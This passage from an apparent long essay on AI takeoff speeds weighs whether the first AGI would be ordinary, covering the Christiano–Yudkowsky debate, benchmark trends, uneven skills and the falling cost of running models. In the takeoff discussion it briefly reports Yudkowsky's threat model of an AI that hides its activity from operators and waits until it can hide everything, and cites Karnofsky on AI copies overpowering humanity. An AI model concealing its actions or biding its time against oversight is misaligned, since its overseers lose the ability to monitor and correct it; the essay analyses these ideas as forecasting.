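Korzekwa's answer is that weapons-grade uranium and plutonium were so scarce that every attempt was very expensive. In the discussion under his essay for AI Impacts, he estimates that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was worth something like a billion dollars. The Manhattan Project was also working in secret and in a hurry, and its bomb would be useful in the war only if it fitted inside an aircraft. Its designers turned to a more complicated plutonium bomb partly because they calculated that the simple kind would be too long for an aircraft to carry. Korzekwa contrasts this with the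 laser, which had at least as large an advantage over earlier lights as the bomb had over TNT. He argues that the laser's inventor could settle for a weak first version because trying again was cheap and nobody needed it to be useful immediately.

A secret government project to build AGI would share the atomic bomb project's secrecy and probably its hurry. It would have no reason to sell intermediate models, so outsiders might see nothing until it had a system far better than anything on the market. But unlike the plutonium in a test bomb, the chips that trained a failed model can train the next one, and researchers can try an idea on a small model before training a large one. The project would therefore probably produce a series of mediocre systems first. Its first AGI might astonish outsiders even if it seemed ordinary to the staff who had used the earlier systems.

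Such a project would also have to overtake the companies. One calculation, made when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, was based on a hypothetical secret American programme that had spent $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. At the rate at which AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power, the extra money would have bought slightly less than four years of progress. That would be an enormous lead in practice, but AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a moderate jump. AI companies now spend billions of dollars, so the lead a government could buy has presumably shrunk.

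### Would a slightly worse AI come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to expect small steps, which is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. If many groups are trying to build a very powerful AI, and a slightly worse one would be nearly as valuable, some group will build the slightly worse one first. A big jump would require all of them to overlook a profitable improvement for years. He therefore expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before anybody has an extremely powerful one, with world output doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, though, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

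Yudkowsky answered the post passage by passage, and he and Christiano then debated it in September 2021. Yudkowsky grants that a powerful AI will have predecessors with nearly the same design, but he denies that they will have nearly the same effect. One of his examples is the pile of uranium and graphite in which physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. An hour earlier the pile was almost critical, but it was not nearly as useful. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not slightly slower aircraft. By his account, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

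Christiano had already tried to answer the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting them for the things humans turned out to be good at, so ability in those things could rise sharply as a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so it should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that such jumps are still possible, since a fairly small change to an ape's brain brought competence in a huge number of new areas at once. AI researchers might find a similar change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leans towards Christiano's view and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing what they learn. It concludes that no argument yet gives good reason to expect a large jump near AGI, but it treats the question as open.

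Christiano expects AI to be earning trillions of dollars a year before it can do everything, so the first AGI would enter an economy that earlier AIs had already changed. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its usual path until some AI crosses a threshold, and then everything to change very quickly. Part of his reason is regulation and bureaucracy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes much longer, so a cleverer AI may have hardly any more effect than its predecessor until it is clever enough to get round the bureaucrats. Another threshold is the ability to hide everything it does. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity would have reason to behave well and wait, so its operators would see no warning before a successor that could hide all of it.

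Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that thresholds exist, but not that the first machine to cross one is impressive. The Chicago pile was an experiment that didn't power anything. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, at about the speed of an ocean liner. The first version to cross a threshold seems to be strong when its other abilities have already improved, as when aeroplanes became fast before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. Something like this could happen with AI if a model already knew far more than any person and worked much faster, and lacked only the reliability to work alone.

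By 2023, Christiano thought that revenue data had started to favour his side. He put that year's revenue from large, general deep-learning systems at about $1 billion. In his model of the fast-takeoff view, AI's yearly impact before takeoff could end up anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, and was equally likely to end up in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. AI had therefore already passed through two of the six steps, which had a two-thirds chance of happening under the fast view but was practically guaranteed under his own. Reaching $1 billion should therefore raise the odds in favour of his view by half, and reaching $100 billion would triple the original odds.

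Another researcher objected that belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much language models will earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so it had been obvious for decades that AI could earn $1 billion without being anywhere near AGI. Christiano answered that anyone who thinks weak AI will never matter much has to set some limit on its revenue, and that this view becomes less believable as revenue approaches the limit. Revenue has since grown past $100 billion a year, according to the combined figures in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, both from August 2026. By Christiano's arithmetic, that warrants the threefold update. But it is only a hundredth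 of $10 trillion, so someone could still easily believe that the important threshold is ahead.

### Jumps in recent AI

AI Impacts' method also works on newer measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra raised the record from 165 to 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The record had been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so two points equal about 50 days of progress. The method then subtracts the time since the previous record, so the jump is smaller than 50 days and possibly zero.

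A ten-year threshold is far too high for a field that moves this fast. Ten years of progress at the current rate would be about 145 points, and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, is only about 41 points below Astra. A jump equal to one year of progress would be almost as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to Astra, which took thirteen months. Such a jump could take AI from slightly below human level to clearly above it, but AI Impacts would not have recorded it. The lack of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore weak evidence that the first AGI will be close to its predecessor in ability.

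GPT-6 Astra raised the record on Epoch's index by about 1%, but doubled it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% on 24 July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on 3 September. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard test software, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. Astra scored far higher the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features.

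AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points for comparison. Among these three scores, the July result has only one, while Astra's has two, just enough for a rough calculation. The record rose by nearly 30 points in the four months to July, or about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months, but they came after only 41 days, about three months earlier than a straight line predicts. On an exponential curve, however, Astra was about three weeks late. The score had grown sixtyfold by July, doubling about every 20 days, so another doubling was due well before September.

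Neither curve suits a score that has to stay between 0 and 100%. An alternative is to treat the score as a success rate and track the odds (successes divided by failures), which have no upper limit. The odds grew about 86-fold in the four months to July. At that pace they would have grown a further 4.5-fold or so by 3 September, but they grew 3.9-fold. By this calculation, Astra was roughly on trend or slightly behind it.

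The odds also help to explain why a bounded score can seem to jump when ability is growing steadily. If the odds of success double every month, a model that starts at 0.5% will spend several months below 10%. It then takes a little over four months to go from 10% to 70%, and slows down as it nears 100%. The steep rise in the middle looks like a breakthrough. A composite index smooths this out because its benchmarks differ in difficulty, so while some scores are rising quickly, others are still near zero or already near the top. But the index can also hide a real jump in one important skill, which might affect only a few of the benchmarks and barely change the total.

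It's also unclear which score on any of these measures would matter most. *If Anyone Builds It*, a website about the danger of superhuman AI, discusses this in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* When a trend is steady, people can often predict the score a year or two ahead, but they can't tell from the trend which score would bring important changes in the real world. The first AGI could score two points above its predecessor on Epoch's index, exactly on trend, and still be the first model that a company could trust to do a whole job alone.

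## Whether a system can be general and still only human-level

A model that can do a whole job alone has to be good enough at every part of it, including the parts that are hardest for AI. By the time its weakest skills are good enough, its strongest may be far better than any employee's. This is the most serious objection to the idea that the first AGI would be ordinary, and it applies even if AI improves smoothly.

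### The last skill to arrive

Suppose that AGI has to match people at n different skills, and that AI reaches human level at them in the years t1, t2 and so on up to tn. The first AGI then arrives in the year

T = max(t1, t2, ..., tn),

which is the year in which the slowest skill gets there. Say that AI reaches the level of the average person at answering exam questions in 2024, at writing software in 2026 and at managing long projects in 2030, and that each skill then improves by one standard deviation of human ability a year. AGI arrives in 2030. By then, the system is six standard deviations above average at exams, four above at software, and exactly average at managing projects. If human ability follows a normal distribution, about one person in 30,000 is four standard deviations above average, and about one in a billion is six above.

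The result depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If each skill gained only a quarter of a standard deviation a year, the same system would be at +1.5, +1 and 0 in 2030, much like a bright person who is not a natural manager. So an AGI could be roughly human-level at everything, but only if the time AI takes to cross the range of human ability is long compared with the gaps between the arrival of different skills.

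The example also assumes that skills keep improving after they pass human level, as they did in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength from results against other players. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when programs overtook the best human, and to 3558 by July 2020. That is about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterwards. In draughts, however, programmers worked out in 2007 how to guarantee at least a draw, which left little more to gain. When a skill has so little room for improvement above the best people, a system can't get far beyond human level in it while its other skills catch up.

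### Speed, memory and copying

An AI that does a task only as well as a person may still do it much faster. According to Genewein and colleagues, digital systems have several advantages that grow with computing power. Current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Their operators can pause them, back them up and copy them along with everything they have learned on the job, whereas a human expert must spend years training each successor. An AI with the legal judgement of an average lawyer might therefore have read far more case law than any lawyer alive, and a firm could run as many copies as it could pay for.

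*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that these advantages count for less while people still have to coordinate the work. A human manager who hands out small pieces of work and checks each result limits the pace, so it hardly matters that the AI finishes its piece in a minute. The essay predicts that this will change once AIs do most of the higher-level work. A supervisor might then arrive each morning to find that the AI team had done the equivalent of two weeks' work overnight.

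This strengthens the objection. While AI is weak at coordinating a project, it can't make full use of its speed or its copies. Once it became average at coordination, it could use both fully, so the overall effect could be much larger than the improvement in that one skill.

### When the weakest skills can lag behind

If AGI only has to match people at most tasks, the system in the example qualifies in 2026, when it reaches human level at two of its three skills. It is then two standard deviations above average at exams and average at software. If its project management had been improving at the same steady rate, it would be four standard deviations below average at that, worse than almost everyone. No human has this mix of abilities, though the system is not superhuman across the board.

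GPT-4 could beat the median student in a wide range of school exams, but it lost at tic-tac-toe and didn't notice that it had lost. The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes this in *The shape of AGI*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory written when GPT-4 was still a leading model. He expected developers to fix some of these oddities, but he thought AI would keep a different mixture of skills from people's because it learns so differently. The gaps have since changed, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues name learning after training, very long tasks and robust planning as clear limitations of current models.

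Second Thoughts attributes the pattern to models' great store of knowledge, which hides weaker reasoning about new problems. A model's training ends before people start using it, so all its work resembles a new employee's first hour. It also needs far more practice than a person does. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. A reader fairly replied that the teenager has already spent about fifteen years learning about the world, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

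One weak skill can hold back a whole job. Google has offered machine translation since 2006, but Barak notes that human translators were still at work, often checking a computer's draft, and that machines lagged behind in legal documents, where mistakes can have serious consequences. This happened even though translation ought to have been easy to automate, since its inputs and outputs are text and examples are plentiful. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person has to do the rest, each person can get through at most ten times as much work, however much better the AI gets at its part.

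The weakest-skill argument therefore counts strongly against the idea that the first AGI would have average ability at everything. It counts much less against an uneven machine that is brilliant at many things and needs a person for the rest. Such a machine could have ordinary effects even though hardly any of its abilities were ordinary.

### Reliability

Almost every job requires reliability, and it has been one of AI's weakest points. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the tasks are mostly in software. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's original estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long.

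METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor, about 1.5 for these two figures, each time the task doubles in length. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% and about seven seconds at 99%. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a few faulty tests could easily account for one failure in a hundred. But an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised cares much more about the horizons at high success rates than about the one at 50%. Newer models have longer horizons, and METR has since revised its tasks, so the ratio between the figures is more informative than the times themselves.

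It's not obvious why long tasks should be so much harder. As Second Thoughts points out, a robot that could assemble ten bookshelves could probably assemble twenty. Long tasks may be harder partly because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes, as a competent person often does. The essay's own explanation is that longer projects call for different skills, such as trying out several designs in the first two weeks.

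Whether the first AGI is unreliable depends on whether the test for AGI includes reliability. If AGI has to be as dependable as a professional, reliability could well be the last skill to arrive, and by then the system would be far ahead of people in other skills. If it only has to succeed at professional tasks about half the time, the first AGI could be as unreliable as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. Meeting the stricter standard could take much longer. Barak observes in a post that self-driving cars could handle 90% or even 99% of situations long before anyone could trust them without supervision.

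### How wide the human range is

How long AI stays near human level also depends on how wide the range of human intelligence is. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two diagrams of intelligence. The first shows the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The second shows the scale he thinks matters for AI, where a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit close together near the low end, and the scale continues far beyond Einstein. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, calls this the "Yudkowsky-Bostrom intelligence chart" because Bostrom also takes this view.

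AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects an inference often drawn from the chart, that AI will pass through the human range very quickly. The argument is that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the step from a slow person to a genius must be small. *The range of human intelligence* gives the organisation's main reply, which is that people differ partly because harmful mutations keep appearing. Breaking a random part of a machine will often make it worse, but adding a random part won't necessarily make it better. Similarly, runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

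Direct comparisons of human ability have produced conflicting results. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites older work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who found that the best and worst of 1,000 people often differ by a factor of only two or three. But a factor of three in output isn't a measure of how hard it would be to build a machine that crosses the gap.

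AI Impacts tried to measure that difficulty more directly by finding out how long machines took to get from beginner level to matching the best people. The table below uses AI Impacts' work on chess, along with *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020).

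| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020). Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds the organisation's earlier data very convincing, but hard to square with the common-sense appeal of Yudkowsky's view that human intelligence spans only a tiny part of what is possible. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. That doesn't refute his chart of the range, because AI can take decades to cross even a tiny part of it.

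The short time for image recognition is a little misleading. The "beginner" level is the median score of five people, AI Impacts researchers and their friends, which was 81% correct with five guesses allowed per picture. The top human level comes from the better of two people who had practised on the test, who still mislabelled 5.1% of the pictures. Hardly anybody labels pictures competitively, so the range is much narrower than that between a novice and a world champion at chess.

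AI seems to have crossed much of the human range in mathematics and programming within about six years, although nobody has dated its progress as carefully as in chess. In 2021, language models solved under 7% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH test. The researchers who tested them estimated that reaching 40% without better methods would take a model with 10^35 parameters. A reader of Barak's post pointed out that GPT-4 scored 73% in 2023 with the help of a tool for running code. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, though this doesn't establish that it equals the best mathematicians.

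In METR data discussed by Second Thoughts, the software tasks that AI could complete grew from those that take a person about three seconds to those that take about two hours, in a little over five years. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Translating a program is easier to specify than designing one, so AI may not have fully passed human level in software either.

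These recent cases probably exaggerate how much faster AI now crosses the human range. If AI reached beginner level at a skill after 2012 and has already matched the best people, it must have crossed the range quickly. The comparison leaves out slower crossings because they are still under way. Handling physical objects may be one of these, as AI Impacts judged robots to be in the fumbling, slow part of the human range at it.

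If AI now goes from beginner to champion at a skill faster than it used to, an AGI with ordinary human ability at everything is less likely. In 1990, a machine that combined the best programs for draughts, chess and Go would have been between a beginner and a champion at all three, because AI took decades to cross that range in each game. If crossing it takes only five years, two skills that enter the range six years apart are never in it at the same time.

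### How quickly a novice would become dominant

Barak gives two reasons for thinking that people will not become useless soon after AI reaches the level of a novice. The first is that a model's capability has grown roughly with the logarithm of the computing power behind it, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount of capability. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. Barak compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student, and says it is nothing like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A model two or four times the size of a novice-level model would therefore still be close to a novice in ability.

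His other reason is that a job uses many skills, so sudden gains in single skills average out, much as they do in Epoch's index. This argument holds up well when firms can split up a job and give AI the parts it does well, as Barak expects them to. It holds up less well when a job needs every skill at once, because performance then depends on the system's weakest skill rather than the average. Such a system may be of little use on its own until its last weakness is fixed, and then become useful quite abruptly.

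Turning the logarithm into a timeline also requires knowing how fast computing power is growing. Barak expects a tenfold increase every five to ten years for a fixed, very large budget, including some gains from better algorithms. Another hundredfold increase, like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, would then take ten to twenty years. Genewein and colleagues estimate much faster growth. They put improvements in hardware at about 1.5 times a year and in algorithms at about three times, or 4.5 times together, which gives a hundredfold increase in about three years on a fixed budget. With spending also growing 2.5 times a year, it takes about two years. Barak's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will go from novice to dominance in weeks, but on Genewein and colleagues' figures the whole passage could still take years rather than decades.

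A reader objected that larger models also acquire abilities, such as using tools and reasoning step by step, that raise their performance further, as the MATH scores suggest. Barak replied that such inventions would make AI improve faster over time but would not change the basic shape of the curve. He even thought they would be needed to keep progress going.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. They think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least counting large groups of AIs working together. But they describe an "abstraction barrier" that might keep individual systems there. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already worked out, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. A model trained on an equally large body of text containing only the science known before Newton would be very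 unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, AI's rapid progress on tests of existing human knowledge may slow as it reaches the edge of that knowledge. Each AI might then stay near human level for years, while organisations of millions of them went well beyond it.

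## What the first AGI would cost to run and how fast the cost would fall

In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that the developer of the first human-level AI would already have the hardware to run a huge number of copies. Creating a model takes far more computation than running it, so the machines that trained the model could start running copies as soon as training ended. He was considering whether AIs could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being cleverer than people. If he is right, the first AGI could have ordinary ability and still be cheap and plentiful from its first day. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, expect it to be expensive at first.

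### How many copies the training hardware could run

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into creating a model, and inference compute is the number it uses each time it runs. The number of copies that can run at once is

copies = cluster speed / compute per copy per second.

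Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He adds that the copies could earn money and rent more hardware, so there might soon be billions of them.

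He adapted these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, after a gigantic training run. Suppose instead that the run is 2,000 times smaller and takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The cluster must then perform about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Suppose also that each copy needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, enough for a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), at two operations per parameter, and produces 100 tokens a second. The cluster could then run about 2.9 million copies at once. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model.

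In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If they never had to wait for anyone, 2.9 million copies would do the work of 29 to 290 million people. Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates that the hardware now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though that estimate covers the whole industry rather than one developer.

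### Ord's reply

Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress by letting models use more inference compute. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better when the chain is longer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that if a model reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. If human-level work takes 1,000 times more, the illustration's 2.9 million copies would be reduced to about 2,900.

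*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which gives a later version of the argument, adds that the extra computation might make the copies slower instead of fewer. A copy that would otherwise work at 10 to 100 times human speed would then work at between a hundredth and a tenth of human speed. Total work per day falls by the same factor either way.

How much this matters depends on how developers reach AGI. Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute improves a model about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The standard way to spend ten times more on pre-training is to make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Each copy then takes 3.2 times as much computation to run, but the developer needs a cluster ten times as fast to finish training in the same time,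 so it can run roughly three times as many copies. If the developer uses ten times more inference instead, the cluster stays the same and the number of copies falls to a tenth. Karnofsky's argument therefore works in full only if AGI comes from larger training runs.

The total bill also depends on how much work the model does. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, I the number of tokens per answer and d the number of answers. Leaving out constants and the later stages of training, the total is roughly

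total compute = N × D + d × N × I.

Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are N = 10^12 parameters, D = 10^13 training tokens and I = 1,000 tokens per answer, so the total cost of inference overtakes the cost of training after ten billion answers. A developer with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost rivalled that of training. For a developer replacing a workforce, even doubling the tokens per answer would be expensive. The first AGI could therefore be affordable for a few very valuable problems long before it was affordable as a replacement for employees.

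Developers may avoid some of the cost by training a second model to give the expensive model's answers directly, a method called distillation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did this repeatedly. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict what the search would find. After 40 days, the program had an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone played about as well as a human professional and used a small fraction of the computation per move. Ord is unsure how far language models could go with this method, but the example suggests that an AGI that needed expensive reasoning at first could have a cheap successor of similar ability.

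Ord thinks there may still be a period when human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace. This would delay the feedback that Karnofsky describes, because nobody can make money by renting hardware for a worker that costs more than it earns. Fewer copies would run, so they would also add less to AI research. Ord thinks such a period would be useful because researchers could study the systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed society.

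### What an hour of AI work has cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to measure how close AI agents were to this point. He used a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows with spending. He divided the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon by the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it. For example, if running a model on a task that takes a person two hours costs $20, the model's hourly cost is $10.

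| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 where its progress levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 on 90-minute tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | About $120 |

A person's hourly cost stays nearly constant as tasks get longer, but extra spending on an AI agent brings less and less improvement. METR (2026) describes this difference in a note on measuring models' ability, and thinks it holds for most tasks today but could change. AI therefore has no single hourly cost, and the same model can be much cheaper than an engineer for a short task but as expensive for a long one. AGI has to be able to do the long tasks too.

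The comparison understates the AI's cost in one respect, because the models fail half of these tasks. If each new attempt were independent and checking were free, the cost per success would double, from $120 to $240 for GPT-5. But checking isn't free, and a model that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. However, the comparison may overstate the cost of OpenAI's models, because METR had to estimate their prices and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. He considers the chart moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as models take on longer tasks, and he warns that if METR's trend in task length continues, the longest tasks may cost more to run than anyone can afford.

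Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the newest models can be expensive to run but argues that the expense doesn't last. Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it can't show how cheaply a later model would do the same work. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds. At that pace, the cost would fall fivefold in a year.

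Costs fall because developers train smaller models to match larger ones, make each token cheaper to produce, and teach models to reason in fewer steps, while chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. If an AI could first do some complicated programming job for $50,000, the faster rate would bring this down to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also cautions that models may need some minimum size to be good at general work, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

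### The $25 threshold

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast has ten steps, one of which is that an AGI will do an hour of human work for less than $25. They gave this step a 16% chance by 2043, the lowest of the ten, assuming that people had already invented the necessary algorithms and a way for AGI to learn quickly.

The low figure comes mostly from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, and they think it 80% likely that an AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of that. If an AGI needed as much computation as they estimate for a brain, the cluster in the earlier illustration could not run even one copy. The illustration assumes 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second per copy, which is far below the bottom of their range. Multiplying that by 1,000 for extra reasoning, as in Ord's reply, gives 2 × 10^16, which is just inside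 the range. Karnofsky's disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about cost therefore comes largely from different views of how much computation human-level thought requires.

Nobody can fully test the 16% estimate yet, because it applies to a machine that can do nearly all valuable work, but the evidence suggests it was too low. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were already doing some software work for less than $25 an hour, though only on shorter tasks and with frequent failures. These models produce useful work with far less computation than the brain estimate would suggest. An AGI built along the same lines could still cost more than $25 an hour when it arrives, because long tasks are expensive, but it would probably have many years before 2043 to become cheaper.

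### Experience curves

In many industries, unit costs fall by a regular percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The formula for this experience curve is

c = c0 × x^(−b),

where c0 is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far and b measures how quickly makers learn. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. He found that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% with every doubling, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 11,000.

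The cost of AI has fallen too fast for an ordinary experience curve to explain. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a fivefold fall takes a little over seven doublings, so the industry would have to multiply its cumulative output by about 150 every year to cut costs fivefold annually. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost has fallen 13-fold a year.

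An experience curve also requires somebody to keep buying the expensive early units. If few customers wanted an AGI at $1,000 an hour, its makers would learn slowly, much as Newcomen's engine went half a century with little improvement. AI developers depend less on those early sales. They can lower the cost of human-level work by finding better algorithms or training smaller models, and pay for this by selling the weaker models that people already use.

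### Why the estimates of falling prices differ

The highest estimates of how fast the cost would fall are based on the price per token. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI calculates that the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores it examined, using prices from late 2021 to early 2025, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the final year, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

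Answers may not get cheaper when tokens do, because a model may use more tokens per answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the price of tokens by the number each model used. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their analysis also covered more models and left out the earliest period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

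Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Each new record tends to be more expensive than the last, even as old scores get cheaper to match. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. The first AGI would probably be expensive too, because matching people on most tasks would set a record. But its cost would probably fall soon afterward, since the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Developers may find the largest savings soon after a model first reaches a given level, as with the easy improvements that Korzekwa expects in any new device.

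Gundlach and colleagues also tried to find out why prices fell. They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22 from this work, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and puts hardware's contribution at about 1.3-fold, for a combined fall of about fourfold a year. The rest of the fall in closed models' prices may come from companies accepting smaller profits, which can't continue indefinitely and might not happen at all if one company had the only AGI.

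The hardware figure is close to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They allowed for chips to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years, or about 1.36 times a year. Their summary doesn't include anything like a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, which would compound to a factor of 100 in a little over four years.

An index covering the whole market fell much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined thousands of posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for a model of fixed ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by an estimated 40% a year, or about 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, the whole fall happened in 2025, and the index rose slightly in the first seven months of 2026. The largest fall within the interval for those seven months is about 17%, whereas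 a fivefold yearly decline would have cut prices by about 60%.

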